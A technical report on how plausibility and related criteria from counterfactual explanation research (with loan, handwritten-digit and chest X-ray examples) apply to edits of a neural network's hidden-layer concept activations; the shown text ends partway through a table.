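# Plausibility constraints from counterfactual explanation research applied to latent concept edits

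## What counterfactual explanations require, and how a hidden layer is edited

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that a model would classify differently, offered to explain the model's decision. For example, a bank whose model rejects a loan applicant earning £30,000 a year might tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A concept edit leaves the input unchanged and instead changes the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, so that they represent a concept a person has chosen, such as the presence of edema (fluid in the lungs) in a chest X-ray. Researchers who make concept edits have borrowed mathematics, vocabulary and some standards for a good alternative from counterfactual explanation. Those standards were developed with people such as loan applicants in mind, so it matters what each one requires and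 why it was introduced.

### A refused loan, worked through

The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposes what people should be told about automated decisions that affect them. A counterfactual explanation could help an applicant understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. The applicant does not need to know how the model works for any of these uses, because the explanation mentions only facts about the applicant and the resulting output.

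A hypothetical lender gives each applicant 50 points, adds one point for each £1,000 of income, and subtracts two points for each £1,000 of existing debt and 1.5 points for each year of age. It approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant aged 50 with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 50 + 30 − 20 − 75 = −15. Each of the following changes would bring the score to zero.

| Change | Features changed | Euclidean distance (thousands of pounds, years) | Weighted distance |
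|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 1 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Debt falls to £2,500 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Age falls to 40 | 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Income up £2,070, debt down £4,140, age down 3.1 years | 3 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

To choose among such alternatives, Wachter and colleagues set up an optimisation:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's output for it, y′ the desired output, and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving away from the original, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. For any fixed λ, the best solution's output falls a little short of the target. With the lender's model and the weighted distance, λ = 0.01 yields an applicant who is 7.8 years younger and still 3.3 points short, while λ = 1 leaves a gap of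 only 0.03 points. In practice, one solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a feature's values from that feature's own median. Changing a feature that varies widely in the population then costs little. The table assumes deviations of £10,000 for income, £3,000 for debt and ten years for age. Under this distance the nearest approved applicant is the one who is ten years younger. Under the plain Euclidean distance it is the one in the last row, with all three features slightly different.

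Wachter and colleagues trained a small network on real data to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unweighted Euclidean distance, the search assigned one student a race of 0.3, though the data code race only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search gave another student a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance, the search left grade averages alone and mostly changed the exam score, but for the two Black students in the example it also changed their race to white. That change is useless as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the prediction depends on race, which a student contesting the decision would want to see.

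### Five criteria

Validity means that the change achieves its goal. For the applicant the test is f(x′) = y′, an approval in place of a refusal. Over many applicants, *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a method for tabular data, scores validity as the share whose altered version flips the decision:

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(f(x'_i) = 1\big)$$

All four rows of the table pass.

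Proximity is the distance d(x, x′), and smaller is better. Sparsity concerns how many things change, where proximity concerns how far they move, a distinction that *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, draws explicitly. For input features the measure is a count:

$$\text{Sparsity}(x, x') = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(x_i \neq x'_i)$$

The income change scores 1 and the last row of the table scores 3, although the last row is much closer in Euclidean distance. Minimising a sum of absolute differences, like the weighted distance above, tends to leave most features unchanged, so Wachter and colleagues obtained some sparsity without a separate term for it. Later methods often add such a term, usually because people find short explanations easier to follow and an applicant can more easily concentrate on one or two changes than on ten.

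Plausibility means that the altered point resembles points that really occur; "realism" means the same here. One simple test measures the average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the training data:

$$\text{Closeness}(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x' - x_{(i)} \rVert$$

Suppose that nearly all the lender's past applicants with debts of £10,000 earned less than £35,000, while many people aged about 50 with an income near £30,000 owed about £2,500. The income change might then lie at an average distance of 0.9 from its five nearest neighbours, and the debt change at 0.2. The debt change would be more plausible, despite being further from the applicant. Other tests estimate the density of the data at x′ or apply an outlier detector, and DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists several of each. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) passes x′ through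 an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign that the point is unusual.

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for wanting counterfactuals to be plausible. A point in an empty region of the data may describe a goal that nobody in a loan applicant's position has reached. Classifiers also tend to be less reliable where training examples are few, so an applicant who reaches such a point may get the loan and then default on it. The second reason concerns the model, so it would apply even if no person had to carry out the change.

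Actionability means that someone could bring the change about by steps open to them. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write A(x) for the set of changes available to a person with features x, which turns the criterion into a membership test:

$$x' - x \in A(x)$$

The set contains no reduction in age, so it rules out the nearest row of the table. Some features can change in only one direction, as when a person gains a doctorate but cannot lose it. Ustun and colleagues object that the original optimisation has no such restriction and can therefore tell people to change what they cannot. Their remedy depends on knowledge from outside the model, because the lender's scoring formula doesn't include the fact that a person can reduce debt but not age.

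Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, combine all these requirements in one expression:

$$\arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \max_{\lambda}\; \underbrace{\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2}_{\text{validity}} + \underbrace{d(x, x')}_{\text{proximity}} + \underbrace{g(x' - x)}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{l(x'; X)}_{\text{plausibility}}$$

The search now covers only actionable points 𝒜. The term g penalises changing many features, and l penalises distance from the data manifold, the thin region of input space where the real data X lie. The added terms can conflict with the old ones. For example, the closest approved applicant may be off the manifold, so staying on it may require moving farther from the original applicant.

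*CEL*, a July 2026 benchmark by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, suggests that such conflicts are common. It compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best on every criterion. The methods that produced the closest counterfactuals, including Wachter's, sometimes placed them in regions with little data. The benchmark's metrics cover validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It treats actionability as a constraint on the data instead of a score, which makes sense because actionability depends on outside knowledge.

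It is less clear whether these numbers capture what people value in an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, sparsity, proximity and closeness to the data each had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value with the combined rating. People did prefer fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations, but the researchers found no significant relation for heart disease. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals also came from a single method that already aims at closeness and plausibility, so the raters may have seen few bad ones. Even so, a good score on a criterion is weak evidence that an explanation helps its reader, and anyone who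 uses a criterion for another purpose needs a reason that applies to that purpose.

### From the input to a hidden layer

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The list that a hidden layer produces for an input x is its activation vector z. Splitting the network at that layer gives a first part h, which computes z = h(x), and a downstream network g, which computes the output g(z).

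*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to a classifier that decides whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The researchers also had labels for 13 more specific concepts, including edema, fracture, pneumonia and lung opacity, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. They trained the classifier without those labels, so no coordinate of z is assigned to represent edema, although information about edema may still be present, spread over many coordinates.

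A probe is a small model trained to extract such information. To build one, researchers run labelled X-rays through h, collect the activation vectors, and fit a function q that predicts each concept from z. In the simplest case, q is linear and converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. If the probe predicts "no edema" for an image where a doctor can see edema, the doctor can correct the prediction. A program then searches for a vector z′ close to z for which the probe's prediction matches the correction, using an objective of the same form as the one for loans. The downstream network computes a new output from z′. Validity here means that the probe makes the requested prediction, whether or not the final decision changes as it had to in the loan example.

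The vector z′ may be one that no X-ray would produce. Suppose the hidden layer had only two coordinates, and both rose with the amount of fluid in the lungs. Healthy lungs give vectors near (1, 1) and lungs with edema give vectors near (3, 3). Training might produce a probe that predicts edema perfectly well from the first coordinate alone. If the doctor asks for edema on an image with vector (1, 1), the closest vector with a reading typical of edema is (3, 1), at a distance of 2. The vector (3, 3), which a real case would give, is about 2.8 away. The probe doesn't use the second coordinate and the distance term penalises changing it, so the edit ends at a pair of values that no image yields.

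Real layers leave far more room for this. In an experiment on synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues edited a 256-coordinate layer using 30 concepts, so the probe's readings left most directions free. The edited vectors mostly stayed among the natural ones when the requested concepts had a low weight, but many lay visibly outside when that weight was doubled. The researchers looked only at the two directions in which the vectors varied most, so a vector that seems ordinary in those two could still be unusual in others.

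An input can also be close to the original without being realistic. Wachter and colleagues noted that a search for the nearest differently classified image tends to find an adversarial example, an image with almost invisible changes that make the model misclassify it. They concluded that an alternative must come from a world that is possible as well as near. For a hidden layer, the natural activation distribution (the vectors the layer produces on real, unedited inputs) plays the role that the data manifold plays for inputs.

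### Three questions about realism

A loan counterfactual is realistic if such an applicant could exist. The word is more ambiguous for a concept edit, where it can describe the concepts, the vector, or what the network does with the vector.

The combination of concepts should be realistic. Edema normally shows on an X-ray as lung opacity, so a doctor who sets edema to "present" and holds lung opacity at "absent" has described a patient who hardly ever appears. One can check this without running the network by counting how often the combination occurs in the labels.

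Another question is whether the activation vector is realistic. The vector (3, 1) matches an ordinary description, a patient with edema, but lies outside the natural activation distribution. The same kinds of plausibility tests apply to activation vectors: distance to the nearest natural vectors, estimated density, and outlier scores. With a perfect probe, any vector read as a combination of concepts that no patient has would be unrealistic, because no natural vector could produce that reading. Actual probes make mistakes, so a real image can produce a reading that is false of the patient. On the larger of the two X-ray datasets that Laguna and colleagues used, a linear probe given one image with a finding and one without ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, averaged over the concepts.

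In the two-coordinate example, whether the downstream network treats the edited vector normally depends on g. If g uses only the first coordinate, its output is the same for (3, 1) as for (3, 3), and the unnatural vector does no harm. If g adds the coordinates and reports a finding above 5, a real case of edema scores 6 but the edited vector scores only 4, so the output stays at "no finding" even though the probe detects edema. A downstream network might also contain a unit that responds only when the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 1. No real X-ray would activate that unit, but the edit does, and the output may then change through a hidden pathway, meaning a route the network does not ordinarily use.

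Outputs alone may not reveal which of these has happened. When Laguna and colleagues used edits to give their original X-ray classifiers the correct findings, the predictions did not usefully improve. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may rely only weakly on those findings. The same result could arise if the edited vectors fell where the downstream network responds poorly. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the computation that follows an edit with the computation on real X-rays that show the same findings.

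## Handwritten digits: separating a counterfactual from an adversarial example

Judging an altered loan application means asking whether such an applicant could exist. Handwritten digits allow a more direct test, because anyone can look at an altered image and say which digit it shows. Researchers often use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 scanned digits. Each is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 brightness values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A person turning a 9 into a 4 would erase the stroke that closes the loop at the top. A search for the nearest image that the classifier labels 4 usually changes the image quite differently.

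### The nearest image with the label 4

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

where x is the original image, y its label (9) and y′ the requested label (4). Wachter and colleagues' objective for loans is the same problem with a penalty in place of the constraint. Since 2014 other researchers have solved it to produce adversarial examples. The formula refers only to the distance and the classifier's output, so it contains nothing about which digit a person would see.

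Suppose a classifier separates 9s from 4s by adding 10 to a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, where ink is 1 and background is 0, and answers 4 when the total exceeds zero. In one image of a 9, the 20 pixels of the stroke that closes the loop have a weight of −0.2 each, the other 90 ink pixels −0.1, and the background pixels 0.1. The image scores 10 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the classifier answers 9. Erasing the whole stroke turns the digit into a 4 and raises the score to 1, so the classifier also answers 4. The Euclidean distance between the two images is √20, or about 4.5.

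A much closer image does the same job. For a linear score s(x) with weights w, the shortest step to the boundary is

$$x' - x = \frac{0 - s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With these weights, the step brightens every background pixel by 0.036, dims the stroke by 0.071 and dims the remaining ink by 0.036, for a total length of only 1.03. If the step is slightly longer, the classifier labels the image a 4, while a person sees a slightly faded 9. Each pixel barely changes, but all 784 changes move the classifier's score toward 4.

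Sparsity does not reliably solve the problem, because it selects the pixels with the most influence on the classifier, which need not be the ones that distinguish a 4 for a reader. If d is a sum of absolute differences, the search concentrates on the pixels with the largest weights. Here it would erase 15 of the 20 pixels in the stroke, but that result depends on a convenient choice of weights. If a dozen scattered background pixels had weights of 0.25, the search would whiten those instead and produce a 9 with specks around it. Browne and Swift cite an extreme case from 2019, in which Su and colleagues found that, for most images, changing one pixel was enough to make a network give a wrong label.

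### Sparsity and plausibility together

In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025) turn a single MNIST 9 into a 4 using different strengths of the sparsity and plausibility requirements. Sparsity alone gives images that resemble adversarial attacks, while plausibility alone gives unrealistic images. Combining the two gives recognisable 4s with few altered pixels.

A plausibility term could make an image less realistic. One of the terms that Sadiku and colleagues use pulls the image towards a weighted average of nearby examples from the target class. They show on a toy dataset that an average over many neighbours can land in a region with little data, and an average of several differently slanted 4s would probably be a blur. The explanation is also less useful if nothing limits the number of changes, because the new image may differ from the old one in slant and thickness as well as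 in the loop, and a reader cannot tell which difference mattered.

Their combined objective is

$$\arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}}\; \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\, L(x', y') - \tau\, \hat q(x', y') + \beta \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p$$

The loss L falls to zero once the classifier prefers the requested label. The function q̂ measures how well x′ fits the real examples of that label, and the last term discourages changes, more sharply when p is small. The set 𝒜 contains the permitted feature values. Sadiku and colleagues call this restriction actionability, but for pixels it only requires brightness to stay within its range, which is much weaker than requiring steps that a person could take.

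In the version they favour, a hard limit on the number of changed features replaces the last term. The program takes a small step that improves the other terms, keeps only as many of the largest changes as the limit allows, resets the remaining pixels to their original values, and repeats this 200 times. They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST test images with a convolutional network. For q̂ they used either the average of neighbours or a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training images as overlapping bell-shaped clusters.

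| Plausibility term | Control on changes | Valid (%) | Pixels changed | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Limit of 25 | 99.1 | 25 | 1.21 |
| Gaussian mixture | Penalty, p = ½ | 98.4 | 77 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian mixture | Penalty, p = 1 | 99.3 | 115 | 1.47 |
| Neighbour average | Limit of 25 | 99.8 | 25 | 1.30 |
| Neighbour average | Penalty, p = ½ | 99.9 | 81 | 1.20 |
| Neighbour average | Penalty, p = 1 | 99.3 | 118 | 1.32 |

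The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and one above 1.5 conventionally marks an outlier. The last row shows an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues. The new method changes about a fifth as many pixels and does no worse on the outlier score. With the Gaussian mixture, versions that changed fewer pixels were more plausible, but with the neighbour average, the version with the best score changed 81 pixels.

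These results support the claim that a counterfactual can change few features and still be reasonably plausible. They are weaker evidence about adversarial images. Every row includes a plausibility term, so only the illustration supports the claim that sparsity alone fails on digits. Sadiku and colleagues also define the outlier score using neighbours from the whole dataset, so a 9 with a few altered pixels could score well by lying close to real 9s. Distance to real 4s would be a more relevant measure.

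### What makes the altered image adversarial

Wachter and colleagues required a counterfactual to describe a possible world, and they also objected that people who make adversarial examples use unsuitable distance measures. Browne and Swift argue that neither point accounts for the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. One-pixel attacks are sparse but still explain nothing. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, so it is hard to call such images impossible.

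Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by the true label. He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that receives a different output, whatever its true label. An adversarial example must receive a different output, be misclassified, and lie within some distance ε of the original. A classifier that is right about every image with a correct answer would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts differ. For an image of another digit, the nearest image it labels 4 would be a counterfactual, but that image would show a 4, so it would not be misclassified.

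By this definition, the faded 9 is an adversarial example because a reader still sees a 9, but the image with the erased stroke is not, because a reader sees a 4. If someone erases half the stroke and readers disagree about the result, the image has no true label, so it falls outside the definition.

The definition is less useful for identifying a good explanation. The faded 9 is the nearest image with a different output, so it is a counterfactual as well as an adversarial example. The redrawn 4 is more than four times as far away and is strictly neither. Freiesleben requires maximal closeness because any unnecessary change can look like a cause. If the new image has both an open loop and a thicker stem, a reader may conclude that thickness matters when it does not. He accepts that a more distant image can still be a relevant explanation, and the redrawn 4 surely is one, but choosing it requires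 a criterion outside his definition.

His test also requires knowledge from outside the model. Looking at a digit is enough to provide it, but for a loan applicant one would need to know whether the altered applicant would repay. Sadiku and colleagues mention a medical case in which changing a patient's symptoms changes the predicted COVID-19 diagnosis but not the infection. A patient could suppress a fever with a tablet, so the change would be realistic and actionable. If it is small enough, it is also adversarial in Freiesleben's sense. Plausibility and actionability alone therefore cannot rule out adversarial examples.

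Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in the meaning of what changed. People understand what an income is, so a change of £15,000 explains a refusal even to someone who thinks the rule unfair, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. Both inputs are lists of numbers and are mathematically alike, so Browne and Swift conclude that a better search procedure cannot produce explanations from raw pixels. They propose looking inside the network instead. If a hidden unit generally responds to hubcaps, one could explain that an image was labelled "building" because that unit had an activation of 0.32, and that a value of 0.87 would have made the label "car".

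Freiesleben objects that attackers also work with meaningful features. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by falsely reporting two extra pets, a change that anyone can understand but that exploits an error in the model. He adds that some methods already produce sensible counterfactual images without using higher-level concepts. The redrawn 4 supports him, since the search uses only pixels and the viewer still sees an open loop. Browne and Swift's claim still holds in a weaker form, which requires the change as a whole to mean something to the viewer even if no single coordinate does.

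Their hubcap example is an early proposal for what this report calls a concept edit. They were cautious about it, noting that researchers had found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A meaningful name for a unit would not be enough to determine whether an edit is a counterfactual or an adversarial example, because nobody can look at an altered activation vector and see its true class.

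Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compare the algorithms in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They show that, for models that are linear or nearly linear around the input, Wachter's method gives the same results as two standard attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, under suitable settings. DeepFool's step is the formula that produced the faded 9. With a target score of zero, Wachter's method and DeepFool would both return that same image for that classifier.

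Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on tabular data about income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the average correlation between Wachter's method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. They ask whether decision makers who issue such explanations are tricking their own models.

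The results do not answer that question, because the comparison never uses the true label of an altered person. Two methods can agree perfectly on a change whether it would really make someone a better credit risk or merely exploits the model. The study does show that calling a search "counterfactual" does not prevent results like the faded 9.

### Keeping the image among real 4s

The most direct way to avoid the faded 9 is to require that the altered image resemble real 4s. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this into a minimum density:

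$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y', \quad \hat p_{y'}(x') \geq \delta$$

Here p̂ estimates how common images like x′ are among examples of the requested label. The method sets δ to the median density of the training examples with that label, so the altered image must be at least as typical as the median 4. To keep the computation fast, it models the examples with a Gaussian mixture and requires the image to fit at least one cluster well enough. Each cluster gives an ellipsoid of acceptable images. The program finds the valid point nearest the original image in each ellipsoid and returns the closest of these.

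Artelt and Hammer tested the constraint on a different set of handwritten digits, with random target labels and two simple classifiers. With softmax regression, a linear method, adding the constraint raised the median log-density of the counterfactuals from −164 to −112 and their median distance from the original from 37 to 110. A decision tree gave almost the same figures. Most of the images they display still show the original digit without the constraint and look like the requested digit with it. They point out that looking at some samples can't replace a proper user study.

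Density is difficult to estimate for large images, so other methods restrict how the image can be built. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, build it from a fixed set of prototypes and search over their weights. If every mixture of the prototypes is plausible, the result must be plausible. This condition is hard to meet for digits, since a mixture of two good 4s may have two faint stems.

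A generative model learns the permitted images from data. One common type, the variational autoencoder, trains a decoder G that turns a short code u into an image. The program searches over codes instead of pixels:

$$\arg\min_{u}\; L\big(f(G(u)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(G(u), x\big)$$

REVISE, a method Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2019, works this way. A well-trained decoder rarely produces images like the faded 9, because faint patterns spread over the whole background are rare in its training data.

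Researchers who study attacks also use generative models, to find "natural" adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one such attack has the same objective as C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, if both use the same generative model and leave all features free to change. With neural networks, the average rank correlation between the two methods' changes was 1.00 on the bail data and 0.98 on the income data. A search through realistic images can return a realistic 9 that the classifier labels as a 4. Requiring realism makes the faded 9 unlikely, but someone still has to look at the image to know which digit it shows.

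### When a realistic image hides the model

Artelt and Hammer prove that the density constraint can give different classifiers the same counterfactual. Among all images that are typical enough of a 4, one is nearest to the original 9. That image is the counterfactual for every classifier that labels it a 4, because it satisfies both conditions and no closer image satisfies the density condition. In their experiment, the linear classifier and the decision tree gave different images without the density constraint and nearly identical ones with it.

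Artelt and Hammer find this convenient because it lets them drop the classifier from the calculation, but it is a serious problem for an explanation. Suppose the training 4s all came from a scanner that left a pale speck in one corner. One classifier uses the shape of the loop, and another uses only the speck. The nearest typical 4 has both an open loop and a speck, so the counterfactual is the same image for both classifiers. Most viewers would conclude that the loop determined the classification, which is false for the second classifier. A sparse search without a plausibility term would have changed the speck and revealed that the second classifier relies on it.

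In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues make the same objection to generative models. They trained a simple MNIST classifier and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, Schut and colleagues' method produced one that looked adversarial, and REVISE produced a believable 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so validity cannot show which one best describes the classifier's behaviour. The realism of the REVISE image comes partly from a second network that had no role in the classifier's decision.

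They propose a separate criterion, faithfulness, meaning consistency with what the model has learned about the data. A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a draw from the real images of the target class, p(x | y′), and faithful if it looks like a draw from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution implied by the classifier's parameters θ. To sample from p_θ(x | y′), one starts with a random image and repeatedly moves it towards a higher score for the target class, adding a little noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual and these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real images of the target class. Their method, ECCCo, searches for a valid, nearby image with a high raw score for the target class and few other likely labels.

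On tabular data, faithfulness and plausibility can diverge considerably. For an ensemble of ordinary networks trained on Californian house prices, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful than REVISE's (unfaithfulness of 3.69 against 3.96) but less plausible (implausibility of 1.94 against 0.58). For an ensemble also trained to generate realistic data, the two methods were about equally faithful (1.40 and 1.39) and close in implausibility (0.69 and 0.59). This fits Altmeyer and colleagues' argument that a faithful explanation should look realistic only when the model has learned something realistic.

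The evidence from digits is much weaker. With the simple MNIST network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter's method and 0.248 for REVISE. Implausibility varied far more, at 0.420, 0.344 and 0.301 respectively. ECCCo's counterfactuals were therefore considerably less realistic, with only a very small gain in faithfulness, its own measure.

It is also debatable whether the measure helps explain why a classifier gave a particular image its label. A classifier can learn to separate digits without representing what a typical 4 looks like, so samples from its implied distribution may reveal little about that decision. The faded 9 also shows something true about the classifier, since that small change does alter its answer. Freiesleben describes a theory from Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people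 do not use. If they are right, a plausibility constraint can exclude from explanations the part of the model's behaviour that its users know least about.

Some evidence suggests that plausibility can also have a drawback for the reader. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones in an abstract setting and found that people learned better from the closest ones. One possible reason is that the closest counterfactual stops just past the point where the answer changes, and so locates that point more precisely. The result may not carry over to the choice between a faded 9 and a redrawn 4, because people have a stronger sense of what is realistic for digits than for an abstract task, and because they can learn nothing from a change too faint to see.

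Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, respond to the conflict by changing the model. If its faithful counterfactuals look unrealistic, they argue, one should train it until they look realistic, instead of hiding the problem with a better search. During training, the program regularly takes some images, picks a different target label for each, and runs a counterfactual search. The training objective is, in outline,

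$$\min_\theta\; \ell(x, y) + \lambda_{1}\big[s_\theta(x'_{\text{late}}, y') - s_\theta(x^{+}, y')\big] + \lambda_{2}\,\ell(x'_{\text{early}}, y)$$

plus a term that keeps the scores from growing too large. The loss ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and s_θ(·, y′) is the model's score for the target label. The second term lowers that score for the finished counterfactual x′_late and raises it for a real image x⁺ of the target class. The third uses an image from an early stage of the search, when no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the model to keep the original label. In the running example, the model learns that a faded 9 is still a 9 and that an unconvincing 4 deserves a lower score than a real one. This separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, and the researchers acknowledge that Freiesleben separates them differently.

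Across nine datasets, the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by about 16%. For MNIST it fell by 6%, and a second measure of plausibility showed no significant change, though the published examples look more like digits than those from an ordinary network. In a test where the top and bottom five rows of pixels had to stay fixed, valid MNIST counterfactuals were 35% farther from the original than before. This would be expected if training had stopped small adversarial changes from changing the model's classification. The trained models were also much more accurate on images the researchers had deliberately perturbed.

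When Altmeyer and colleagues used REVISE to produce the counterfactuals for training, plausibility often improved less than with ECCCo and was more likely to get worse. They take this as a sign that images that depend heavily on a generative model contain less information about the classifier's faults. Training with counterfactuals is an option only for someone who can train the classifier, although using them for just the second half of training also brought improvements. Someone explaining a finished classifier still has to choose between an image that looks like a 4 and one that shows what the classifier responds to.

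## A classifier edited to match concepts supplied by its user

The true class of an altered activation vector can't be observed, so the method of Laguna and colleagues relies on the user to state in advance what the vector should represent. In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. A probe reads concepts such as "fierce", "timid" and "muscle" from a hidden layer, and the user corrects several of the readings. A program then edits the layer's activations to match the corrected readings, and the downstream network's output changes to "grizzly bear".

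### The edit, step by step

The first step is to train the probe q on a fairly small set of examples with concept labels c:

$$\min_{q} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_c\big(q(z_i), c_i\big), \qquad z_i = h(x_i)$$

The loss 𝓛_c penalises wrong readings.

The second step is to find a new activation vector for one image, given the values c′ that the user wants. Ideally it would be the nearest vector that gives exactly those readings:

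$$\arg\min_{z'}\; d(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(z') = c'$$

In practice, Laguna and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{z'}\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

The program starts at z and takes small steps that reduce this sum until the vector almost stops changing or the program reaches a step limit. Third, the program runs the downstream network on the result, z′, and shows the user the new output, g(z′).

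The penalty term measures validity, the distance term measures proximity, and λ sets the balance between them. Laguna and colleagues credit this trade-off to Wachter and colleagues and to later counterfactual work by Mothilal and colleagues. The objective has no term for plausibility or sparsity. It also doesn't restrict which changes are allowed, and hardly needs to, since a program can set the values in a hidden layer to any numbers.

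The objective does not include the downstream network g, so an edit can produce the desired probe output without affecting g's decision. The edit can also exploit the probe's mistakes, much as an adversarial image exploits a classifier's.

Validity does not depend on the request being true, either. In another example, the network correctly recognises a grizzly bear, and the user changes the concepts until it answers "polar bear". Both edits are valid in the same sense, although one corrects the network and the other misleads it. (Conceptual counterfactual explanations reverse the task and search for the concepts that would change the label.)

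A linear probe also limits the possible edits. It has one list of weights for each concept, and under the Euclidean distance the change z′ − z is always a weighted sum of those lists. With 30 concepts and a 256-coordinate layer, the edit leaves z unchanged along at least 226 independent directions, even if the values along them normally vary with the concepts.

### Two correlated coordinates

A layer with two coordinates shows how this can affect plausibility. Suppose that, on real inputs, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The probe's logit, which it converts into a probability, is twice the first coordinate. An image gives z = (1, 1), so the logit is 2 and the probe assigns the concept a probability of 0.88. The user asks for a logit of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

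The first coordinate has to fall to −1. The probe doesn't use the second coordinate, so the nearest vector in Euclidean distance keeps it unchanged, and the edit ends at (−1, 1).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual this vector is. It takes account of how much the data vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together:

$$D^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of the natural vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. In this example the formula reduces to

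$$D^2(z) = z_1^2 + \frac{(z_2 - 0.8\,z_1)^2}{0.36}$$

The first part is large when the first coordinate is unusual, and the second part is large when the second coordinate is unusual given the first. The original vector scores 1 + 0.11 = 1.11. The edited vector scores 1 + 9 = 10, mostly because a second coordinate of 1 rarely accompanies a first coordinate of −1. If the natural vectors follow a normal distribution, about 57% of them score higher than the original, but only 0.7% score higher than the edited one.

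Using the same matrix Σ to define the distance d from z to z′ avoids the problem, because the program then minimizes the change relative to the natural pattern of variation. When the first coordinate falls by 2, the second falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the edit ends at (−1, −0.6). This vector has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.11, the same as the original, and the probe gives the same reading for both edits.

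With the Euclidean distance, the user can make edits plausible only by lowering λ. The table shows the results for several values of λ, with the squared Euclidean distance in the objective and "concept absent" as the target.

| λ | Edited vector | Probability from the probe | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | (0.83, 1) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | (0.44, 1) | 0.71 | 1.4 |
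| 3.2 | (−0.23, 1) | 0.39 | 4.0 |
| 16.8 | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 10.0 |

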